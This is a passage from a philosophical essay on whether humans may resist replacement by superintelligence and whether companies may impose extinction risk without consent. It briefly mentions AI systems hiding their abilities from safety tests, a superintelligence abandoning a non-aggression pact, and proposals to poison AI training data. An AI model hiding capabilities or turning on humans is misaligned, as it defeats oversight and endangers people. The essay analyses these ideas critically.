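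If we replace the aliens with a superintelligence, this is close to the case in which Richard Sutton said humanity's end would be OK. Singer accepted the challenge, writing in a reply that Grau quotes, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could ever find no alternative to removing us, but if that were so, he thought we should reject our tribal instinct. Savulescu answered that self-interest might justify resistance even if morality demanded otherwise. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether people with universal principles could defend resistance on moral grounds. He also notes that Savulescu seems willing, in the end, to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line.

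Singer and Savulescu both concede more than they need to. Kantians hold that nobody may kill a rational being for the sake of a benefit. If they are right, humans have a right to resist removal, based on a principle that the aliens ought to share. Williams's last case is a serious problem for people who care only about the total good, but much less so for people who believe in rights.

A right to self-government would also rule out most of what the managers do, because nobody asked them to do it. Rights stop being a sufficient objection only when people agree to the change. If friendly machines persuaded each generation to give up a little more of its way of life, until nobody wanted human children or human music, those who resisted could not complain that their rights had been violated. They could say only that something of ours ought to continue. Anyone who objects to a voluntary replacement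 by happier minds is in the same position, and therefore needs Williams's appeal to loyalty.

### Humans and persons

Shelly Kagan, who defends a hierarchy of moral status, thinks most people are not speciesists. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) says he long found Singer's charge compelling but came to doubt it. In a lecture described in *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he argued that no one thinks Superman, who comes from Krypton, matters less because he belongs to another species. Kagan concludes that most of us are "personists", who care whether somebody is a person.

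Superman may be too easy a case, since he looks human, grew up in Kansas and rescues people. But even if he disliked humans and lived alone at the North Pole, torturing him would be as wrong as torturing anyone else. A conscious superintelligence that had plans and acted for reasons would also be a person, so a personist would have no excuse for ignoring its pain. She could still fight the superintelligence, just as we would resist ten billion people from Krypton if they came to take the Earth, without thinking that their pain mattered less than ours.

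Personism has trouble with humans who are not persons. Kagan therefore suggests "modal personism", which gives special weight to any being that *could have been* a person, even if it never will be. A woman born with severe brain damage qualifies if she would have developed normally had her mother not caught an infection. A pig presumably doesn't qualify, because it could not have been a person.

This idea is hard to apply to software. A simple chatbot might have been a person if its makers had trained it with a million times as much computing power. If the result would still have been the same chatbot, a great deal of software might be entitled to special treatment. Otherwise, Kagan needs to explain what makes a program the same program. We have a rough idea of which changes a human being could have undergone and still been the same individual, but almost no idea of which changes a program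 could have.

Kagan isn't confident that modal personism can be defended. In *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, Doran Smolkin defends a version of it but rejects Kagan's account of what makes something a mere prejudice. In *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* (2020), Samuel Director says that many philosophers have found Kagan's argument about prejudice deeply unsatisfactory. Director offers a different argument for the same conclusion, that someone can be a speciesist without being prejudiced.

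Savulescu objects more directly to caring about species. He says that being human is only a matter of having certain chromosomes or being able to breed with certain other animals, and that neither fact matters morally. If half the population turned out to be made of silicon, he expects that we wouldn't much mind. Grau replies that this discredits only the biologist's idea of a species. The everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics, and the silicon half would probably fit it.

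That reply answers the charge that Williams's view is arbitrary. But if our neighbours count as human because they live as we do, artificial children who grew up among us might count too. Humanity, in this everyday sense, could then survive even if John Danaher's androids inherited the Earth.

### Loyalty to one's family

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery gave a simpler defence of loyalty in 2025. She agreed that it would be hard to justify a theory on which only biological humans have value. She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her own family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

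Panickssery would accept very gradual improvement if each generation came from the last and approved of the next, which is roughly how chimpanzee-like apes turned into humans. She contrasts this with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She also thinks a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build if human extinction were nearly certain anyway.

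She says biology built this preference into her, but that can't justify it. Biology may also have given people a desire to hurt their rivals, which decent people resist. A better defence is that most of us, after thinking about it, still approve of loving our families, and we would pity someone who loved his children exactly as much as he loved strangers.

The example of sterilising relatives mixes disloyalty with another wrong, because forced sterilisation is terrible whoever comes next. To test loyalty alone, we should imagine a family that freely decides to have no more children and leaves its house to a kinder family. An uncle might be very sad and reasonably try to change their minds, but it is harder to say that anyone has done wrong.

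Adoption also complicates the analogy with family loyalty. Parents love adopted children who aren't related to them, so this loyalty doesn't depend on shared genes. People could come to feel the same about artificial beings they had brought up, and might find some of them easier to love than humans. Family loyalty is therefore a reason to refuse only successors who are strangers to us, and some machines might not be.

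### Helping your own and harming others

Loyalty generally justifies favouring one's own when giving help, but it doesn't justify harming outsiders. If a father on a sinking ferry has one spare life jacket, he may give it to his daughter instead of to another child, but he may not take another child's jacket for her.

If loyalty to humanity works in the same way, people may decline to build their successors, since they take nothing from a machine by not making it. They may also give their money to a children's hospital instead of buying more computing power for digital minds. But they must not create conscious machines and make them miserable to get more use out of them, or delete contented ones to save on electricity.

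Even a preference in giving help has limits. The same father, if he is a judge, must not favour his daughter in court. A government that rationed electricity among humans and conscious machines would be more like the judge than the father, at least if the machines had become members of the society. Governments favour their own citizens over foreigners, but a decent government doesn't let foreign residents starve.

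Machines could be loyal to their own kind too. Panickssery said in discussion that it would be odd to tell other people they ought to prefer her family to theirs. It would be just as odd to tell machines they ought to prefer humans to machines. So loyalty can explain why humans may resist being replaced, but it doesn't show that machines, or humans who feel no such loyalty, are mistaken about which future is better.

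Williams quotes the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who held that a tiger is in the right when it attacks him, and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. Two groups that have to share a planet need a better rule than that. The rule about the life jackets is a start, because it lets each side favour its own while leaving the other's jackets alone. Williams thought that a pact of non-aggression, with each side keeping its distance, might be the best we could do with aliens very unlike us. Such a pact would protect humans from a superintelligence only if the superintelligence still honoured it when it no longer needed to.

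### Why the same reasoning doesn't excuse racism

Preferring humanity differs from racism largely because racists have done far more than prefer their own. They enslaved people, took their land and told lies about them. The limit on harming outsiders rules all of this out, even for a racist who says that he, too, is only being loyal to his own kind.

That answer is incomplete. A landlord who rents only to white tenants because he feels at home with them may attack nobody and believe nothing false about anyone, but most people think he acts wrongly. If a mild preference for one's own race is wrong even in deciding whom to help, a mild preference for one's own species might be wrong too.

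Williams noticed that people of a critical disposition tend to oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but favour it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He thought why they do so was a good question, but did not pursue it. One likely reason is the effect on outsiders. When a powerful group keeps the houses and jobs for itself, outsiders have nowhere else to find them, but singers turned away from a choir that admits only Basque speakers can join plenty of others.

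On this explanation, whether preferring humanity is objectionable depends on who has power. At present, people decide whether AI systems run, what they do and when they end. If any of these systems is conscious, a "humans first" rule has something in common with the landlord's. If a superintelligence arrived and humans became the weaker group, the same loyalty would look more like the Basques'.

A critic can reply that humans are deciding whether to build a superintelligence while they are dominant, so refusing would be using their power to keep a rival out. But unlike the people the landlord turns away, who need somewhere to live, a machine that nobody builds has no needs. A town that decides not to grow doesn't wrong the people who would have been born there, unless possible people have a claim to exist. The critic's objection is much stronger once conscious machines exist and ask for better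 treatment. Loyalty to humanity is therefore a better reason for not creating such machines than for keeping them subordinate afterwards.

### The Pope and the new humanists

Religious believers can defend humanity without appealing to loyalty. On 25 May 2026 the Vatican released Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, on protecting human beings in an age of AI. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers.

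In Catholic teaching, God made human beings in his own image, so each person has a dignity that doesn't depend on what they can do. A newborn baby and a man with dementia both have it, so a machine could not gain a right over them by being more intelligent. The Church also teaches that a person is a unity of body and soul. This counts against the more ambitious forms of transhumanism, the movement to turn humans into something better through technology. If a woman's body is part of who she is, she would not survive by having her mind uploaded to a computer.

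If all this is true, human life matters to God, so Williams is wrong that it matters only from our point of view. Protecting humans would then be no more arbitrary than protecting anything else of great value. The argument gives people who don't share the faith no reason to accept it. It also leaves open what we would owe a conscious machine, since God might care about machines too. Williams observes that many Christians are now less impressed by the idea that God must care more about humans than about any other creature.

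The same month, Vox published a secular defence, *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), in which the journalist Sigal Samuel interviews the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Vallor is a humanist, but she admits that humanism has a bad record, because some humanists imagined that other living things could not have feelings, intelligence or moral standing. She thinks people who have corrected these errors can easily turn against humanity itself, and then call anyone who doesn't join them a romantic stuck in the past.

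Humanism seems possible without the old errors. A woman can love Welsh and want her grandchildren to speak it without thinking French is inferior. Likewise, she can accept that pigs suffer and that machines might one day, and still want humans to exist in a thousand years.

Vallor regards contempt for humanity as a symptom of loneliness, tiredness and failing institutions. That may explain why the attitude is spreading, but it doesn't show that the attitude is wrong. Samuel gave a better reply when a reader wrote to her, "I'm disgusted to be a human." She answered that hating humanity lets us off too easily, because it means expecting nothing of us. Someone who thinks that humans have wrecked the planet can sit back and hope for better beings to replace them, but he would have to do some work to help repair the damage.

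## May some people take this gamble for everyone?

Suppose a company can switch on a superintelligence tomorrow. There is a 10 percent chance that it will kill everyone. Otherwise, everyone will get a hundred healthy years on top of the forty that the average person has left. Launching would give people 126 more years on average (0.9 × 140) instead of 40. Even if this is a good bet, somebody has to decide whether to make it, and almost everyone whose life is at stake is outside the company.

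The 10 percent figure isn't far-fetched. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, notes that Dario Amodei put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent in a 2023 interview.

### The patient and her neighbour

A patient may accept a 10 percent risk of dying in surgery because she is risking her own life. Her agreement permits the surgeon to do what would otherwise be a serious assault. She can't agree on behalf of a neighbour with the same disease and the same odds, and the surgeon can't operate on him without his consent. Bostrom's comparison of launching a superintelligence with risky surgery omits this requirement, and Häggström complains that he "says not a word about consent".

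Most people can say whether they want a superintelligence, so a company that guesses at their wishes instead of asking doesn't have the excuse doctors have when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. The doctors guess what the patient would want because she can't answer and may die if they wait.

Sharing the danger doesn't justify developers in imposing it on others. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, including himself. He still needs his passengers' permission, and he asks for it. Häggström thinks Sam Altman has an even stronger duty of restraint when he decides whether to release a new model, because nobody knows the odds, billions of lives are at stake, and Altman has asked hardly any of those people.

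The comparison is unfair to Altman in one respect, because curing cancer matters far more than saving five minutes. In a fairer version, the taxi would be carrying sick passengers to a hospital across the canal, and some of them might want the driver to jump it. He would still have to ask them, and he would have a real problem if they disagreed.

Scientists have risked everyone's life before. In 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project studied whether the first nuclear test, held that July, might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead without asking the public. Häggström quotes their report, which ends by calling further work "highly desirable", but the report is dated 1946, so this may not be what they thought before the test. They were right about the atmosphere, but that doesn't settle whether they were entitled to take the risk for everyone.

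### Adding up gains and losses

The simplest way to judge an imposed risk is to multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability and add up the results for everybody. This method favours the launch, since eight billion people would gain an average of 86 years each. Under this method, a person's refusal would count only if being overruled upset her.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on risk points out that comparing risks by expected deaths does not allow special caution about disasters. By that measure, a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die (0.0005 expected deaths) is better than a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies (0.001 expected deaths). Many reasonable people would prefer the second risk.

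Some utilitarians judge a risky act by its actual outcome. By that standard, a company that launched a superintelligence and got lucky would have acted rightly. Most people would still call the company reckless, and the standard can't guide anyone who has to decide before knowing the outcome.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest risk of human extinction they would accept from continued AI development. His own is 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't state his, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10 percent or more. He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35. Aaronson's willingness to accept a 2 percent risk for himself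 also doesn't entitle him to accept it for other people.

### A right not to be endangered

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger, and the gun doesn't fire. The stranger never finds out and suffers no harm. Smith argues in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that the man has still violated the stranger's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to stop him, and the state could punish him.

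People can't have a right against every risk, since making toast has a tiny chance of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. They might have a right only against risks above some threshold, but this has odd results. Suppose a factory owner can dump a chemical in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming his only neighbour, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. If the threshold lies between these two chances, he violates his neighbour's right by using the pond but nobody's rights by using the river, although the river gives him about a 63 percent chance of harming somebody.

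Any sensible threshold would rule out a launch with a 10 percent risk, which is what a sleeper would face from a revolver with ten chambers and one bullet. It is harder to say whether the benefits of a launch make a difference, since the roulette player offers his victim nothing. Suppose he instead injects sleeping strangers with a drug that kills one in ten and gives the others an extra century of life. Many survivors would be grateful, but it still seems wrong to do this without waking them to ask, so good odds don't seem to cancel the right.

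Smith also argues that probability isn't all that matters. A man who picks a revolver at random from a large enough collection, only one of which is loaded, may put the sleeper at less risk than someone making toast does, but he acts much worse. Smith therefore considers how abnormal the harm would be. A revolver firing needs no special explanation, because the bullet was simply in that chamber, but if a toaster burns down a house, something must have gone wrong, such as a fault in the wiring. A superintelligence would be more like the revolver if its makers couldn't predict what aims it would have. Safety work could make it more like the toaster, so that it would kill people only if a safeguard known to work had failed.

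Even a real right can sometimes be overridden. A man may take his neighbour's medicine without asking if he will otherwise die. The encyclopedia article suggests that people may also impose risks on one another as part of a fair system that benefits everyone. For example, you may drive past my house because I may drive past yours. Launching a superintelligence fits this reasoning badly, because a farmer in Malawi puts nobody in San Francisco in comparable danger and might never get any medical treatments it produced. A fair exchange of risks also assumes that both sides will survive to continue it, which a launch might prevent.

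### Complaints before and after

Contractualists, who look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, disagree about whose complaints to consider when an act is risky. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects before the act, while ex post contractualists consider the complaints of whoever will end up losing.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference between the ex ante and ex post views with an example from Frick. A million children will die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of perfect health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine has an expected value of 9.99 for each child, so the ex ante view favours it. The ex post view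 favours the first, because the second will kill about a thousand children, and dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg.

Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes what is right depend too much on what we don't know. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which won't stop a bullet. You must let him either shoot the person in the weak box or fire at the other 25, who would survive but with disfigurements that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, sacrificing whoever is in the weak box gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.62, while saving that person gives each only 9.52. The ex ante view then implies that you should let that person die, and Rüger sees no reason why not knowing who it is should make that right.

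The two views largely agree about the launch, because everybody wins or loses together. With the second vaccine, some children will almost certainly die, though we don't know which, whereas the launch might kill no one. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes ex post views as discounting a complaint by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm. The ex ante view discounts it by each person's own chance, and for the launch both chances are 10 percent. If the launch instead exposed each person to a separate 10 percent risk, about 800 million people would almost certainly die, and the ex post view would count their complaints in full. Oddly, the ex post view therefore makes a gamble that might end humanity easier to justify than a launch that would almost certainly leave seven billion people alive.

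A woman with one year to live would have about 91 years left on average if the company launched, so she would lose about 90 years if it didn't. An Amish farmer with forty years left, who would refuse all the new treatments, would lose four years on average from a launch. Her complaint against refusing to launch is far larger than his against launching, so on these numbers both kinds of contractualist seem to have to allow the launch.

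But contractualists judge general principles, and the principle behind this launch is that anyone may expose all of humanity to a 10 percent risk of death if he thinks the average benefit is large enough. If people acted on it ten times, humanity would have a 35 percent chance of surviving. Even the dying woman has reason to reject it, since she wants to live through the century she hopes to gain. She would want somebody other than the gambler to check the odds, and a limit on how often anyone could gamble.

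People can also reject a risk if a safer way of getting a similar benefit is available. Endörfer (2025) makes this point in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, crediting the philosopher Yunmeng Cai. If three more years of safety work would halve the risk, most people could reasonably ask for that delay, though the woman with one year left can't wait that long.

### Votes, representatives and payment

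Häggström accepts that eight billion people can't each have a veto, since this would amount to banning the technology. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In his later reply to Bostrom, he says a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree.

Even a 60 percent majority would leave 3.2 billion people who had refused. A majority has no right to play Russian roulette with a minority's lives, but these voters would be risking their own lives too, and a refusal would deny a cure to everyone who wanted one. If everybody has to live with the same decision, a vote at least treats them as equals. Approving a launch should probably take more than a bare majority, since voters can reverse a refusal the following year but can't reverse extinction. Parents would also have to decide for more than two billion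 children, and a decent parent doesn't agree to dangerous surgery on a healthy child just because it might do her good.

Elected representatives could decide instead, but the US Congress represents only about 4 percent of the world's population. It could give the company legal permission, but it couldn't consent for Nigerians. A treaty between most of the world's governments would come closer to universal consent, though many of those governments don't represent their own people.

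Voters would also need to know the risk. In 2025, Häggström argued that the companies' safety tests can't determine it. No finite number of tests covers every situation a system will meet, a clever system may hide its abilities, and a company has to run the system internally to test it, which may already be dangerous. If he is right, nobody can honestly tell voters whether the risk is 2, 10 or 40 percent.

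Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average well-being, which favours the launch. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. This rule doesn't clearly rule out a launch, because some children will die of malaria without one. According to the encyclopedia article, it is doubtful that these imaginary choices help with real risks. In any case, people aren't bound by what they would have agreed to, just as a man doesn't owe a dealer for a car he would have bought if offered it.

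Compensation can make some risks acceptable. Endörfer considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. The accident had a one-in-a-million chance of happening to him, and $500,000 would make up for it. Before the accident, a promise of $500,000 if it happens is worth the same to him as 50 cents paid in advance. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell the injured Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents, so he prefers to judge the risk afterwards, which is called the ex post view. This view can permit air travel as long as victims get enough compensation after an accident.

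After a fatal launch, nobody would be left to pay or be paid, so the company would have to pay in advance. If we value a life at $1 million, far less than American regulators value it, a 10 percent risk of death costs $100,000 per person. For eight billion people, that comes to $800 trillion, or about seven times what the world produces in a year. The company could promise people a share of its profits instead, but they would collect only if the launch succeeded, in which case there would be no deaths to compensate.

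### Nobody agreed to wait, either

Supporters of an early launch can reply that refusing one isn't neutral, because the people who would die during a delay didn't consent to it. This is a good objection to requiring everyone's consent for any action, since that rule would forbid a ban as well as a launch.

But the two cases differ, because disease will kill the woman with one year left, whereas the company would kill the farmer. Most people think a person's claim not to be killed is stronger than someone else's claim to be saved by dangerous means. If the only ambulance in town had a 10 percent chance of blowing up the whole town, the residents could refuse to let anyone start it. They would not have murdered the patient, but they would owe her a serious effort to repair the ambulance or find another.

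Once the ambulance was safe, stopping it would be much closer to killing her. Anyone who enforces a pause on AI therefore has to keep checking whether the pause is still necessary.

### What people say they want

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The second condition is a demand for consent. The signatures show that very different people support the statement, but not that most people do.

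Polls are better evidence of that. The institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults found that 64 percent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either until it was proven safe and controllable or ever. The 64 percent includes people who would welcome a safe superintelligence. Only 5 percent favoured fast development with little regulation. In January 2025, YouGov asked about 2,300 British adults similar questions for another campaign group, Control AI, and 60 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Häggström cites polls like these as signs of a silent majority for slowing down, at least in the West.

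Campaigners paid for both surveys and may have chosen questions that helped their cause. The Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign on AI, asked roughly 5,000 Americans in June 2025 how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. This suggests the worry is real, although Pew's question was much milder than those in the other two surveys.

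Americans and Britons make up about 5 percent of humanity, and people in other countries may feel differently. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. This is weak evidence about attitudes to superintelligence, but it is a reason not to treat Western opinion as the world's. None of these polls offered people the gamble itself, with its 10 percent risk and its extra century, so they don't prove that well-informed people would refuse it. But a company that wants to risk everybody's life needs evidence that people agree, and these polls don't provide any.

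Wagman (2026) reports Amodei's view that AI leaders, himself included, should not decide the technology's future. At the presentation of Pope Leo's encyclical, Amodei's co-founder Christopher Olah admitted that AI companies face "incentives and constraints that can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to slow down is consistent with these statements. But if the companies alone agreed on a slower pace, they would still be deciding how much risk everyone else should face.

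Häggström doesn't trust Amodei to ask permission before launching a singularity, and cites as evidence the closing words of an earlier Amodei essay, "We have no time to lose". That may be unfair, because the essay is mostly about AI's dangers, and Amodei could just as well have been urging readers to deal with them.

### People who are already paying

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres think grand talk about humanity's future distracts from the people AI already harms. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they trace the effort to build human-level AI to a family of movements that includes transhumanism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They argue these movements have roots in eugenics. They say companies talk about safety and benefiting humanity to avoid answering for systems that hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power. They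 would rather researchers built limited systems for specific tasks.

The argument about eugenics is weaker than the complaint about harm. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, objects in The Immanent Frame that eugenics was ordinary science in its day. Statistics developed alongside it, so a link to eugenics is too common to discredit AI in particular. The complaint about harm doesn't depend on this history, because a worker with a bad job can make it whatever her employer's intellectual predecessors believed.

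Some of the harm is well documented. In 2023, *Time* reported that an OpenAI contractor in Kenya paid workers less than $2 an hour to read descriptions of child abuse and torture so that ChatGPT could learn to avoid such material. Other harms are harder to measure. Torres asked a class of 350 students to raise their hands if they knew someone in the class who had used a chatbot to write a whole assignment. Two thirds did, though a few well-known cheats could account for most of the hands.

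Torres also cites Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Early evidence for this forecast was mixed. Stanford economists found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to employment in less exposed jobs. A study of 25,000 Danish workers that year found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies cover only the first years of chatbots, so neither is a good guide to what superintelligence would do. Even if everyone eventually benefits, a woman who loses her career at 24 will have been harmed without her consent.

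It is less clear that visions of the far future are to blame. A firm can replace its clerks to save money without having any view of the far future, and Bostrom's estimate of the future lives at stake led him to put safety ahead of speed. The complaint does apply to anyone who tells the Kenyan worker that her hardship is trivial compared with trillions of future lives.

Curran gives her a reply. Suppose a philanthropist can either save ten dying patients or pay for AI safety research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of death for a hundred million people. The research would save 50 lives on average, but it would only slightly improve each person's chance of survival, while each patient would otherwise die. Philosophers who refuse to add up many tiny claims against a few large ones would save the patients. Curran argues that, for the same reason, people in the far future usually have very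 weak claims on us. This doesn't make a launch with a 10 percent risk of death acceptable, because that risk is a hundred thousand times the one in Curran's example and threatens people who are alive now.

### Can a wish be wrong?

The engineer with the fatal lung disease hopes for a superintelligence that will cure him. His hope endangers nobody, so it is hard to see whom he could wrong. But people can still criticise a wish. If a man longs for his rich aunt to die, his wish reflects badly on him even if he never harms her. The philosopher Robert Adams argued in *Involuntary Sins* (1985) that people can be to blame for attitudes they didn't choose, such as contempt or ingratitude.

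A patient who hopes for a kidney is different from the nephew, even though she may get one only if a stranger dies, because she would be just as happy with a kidney grown in a laboratory. The engineer is like her, since a harmless cure would delight him. A successionist who would be disappointed if humans survived alongside flourishing machines is more like the nephew.

The researcher who told Vox that he was "okay with" human extinction "on the cosmic level" falls between them. He may not want anybody to die, but he seems not to mind much if they do. Indifference to eight billion deaths is a serious fault in a person, even if he never acts on it. That charge wouldn't apply if he meant a peaceful ending that people had chosen. Believing that happy machines would make a better world isn't a fault in itself, since someone can believe it and still refuse to harm anyone to bring it about.

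### Persuading people

Arguing openly for superintelligence helps people decide whether to consent to the gamble, since they can't judge it properly if nobody may defend it. An advocate does wrong when she bypasses their judgment, for example by promising cures without mentioning the risk, or by secretly paying politicians to block safety laws. She respects people's right to decide when she tries to convince them to accept the gamble, but not when she urges a company to launch a superintelligence regardless of what they think.

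Opponents should meet the same standard. Torres recommends boycotts, protests and pressure on elected representatives, all of which leave other people free to disagree. Torres also recommends data poisoning, or planting corrupted material to spoil AI training. That is closer to sabotage and needs a stronger justification.

### Building it

Developers often say that they don't intend to hurt anyone. Intent matters under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. The doctrine allows an act that does both good and harm if the harm is neither the aim nor a means to the good, and the good is great enough. It may justify a bomber who attacks an arms factory and foresees that some people living nearby will die, but not one who kills the same people to terrify the survivors.

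By this test, a developer who builds a superintelligence in order to remove humans acts wrongly, no matter how wonderful their successors would be. A developer who wants to cure diseases, and foresees a risk of extinction without intending it, doesn't automatically fail. But good intentions alone don't excuse much. Smith imagines a man who plays very low-risk Russian roulette on a sleeping person for a slice of toast. He wants only the toast, but he is hardly better than someone who enjoys the danger.

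Curing diseases is a far better reason to take a risk than making toast, so the developer's case depends on whether the risk is necessary and whether the people who bear it agree. The company with the 10 percent risk would act wrongly on both counts if it launched tomorrow, while more safety work could lower the risk and most people hadn't agreed to it.

Building towards a superintelligence differs from launching one because the company can still stop. A developer might also say that others will build it anyway and that she would do it more safely. Suppose her rivals would expose everyone to a 20 percent risk, and her joining the race would cut this to 15 percent. Even people who hate the race would then have reason to want her in it. But if her joining makes everyone hurry and raises the risk to 25 percent, she has made things worse, even though she meant to make them safer.

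Häggström's history of the industry suggests the second possibility is serious. DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. People who distrusted DeepMind started OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI started Anthropic and xAI. Each group may have been sincere, but they can't all have been the safest, and together they created the race that each now cites as a reason not to stop. A developer who relies on this defence should let outsiders test it and should say in advance what evidence would make her stop. An employee who works only on making the systems safer has a better defence than one who makes them more powerful, unless her safety work mainly helps the company launch sooner.
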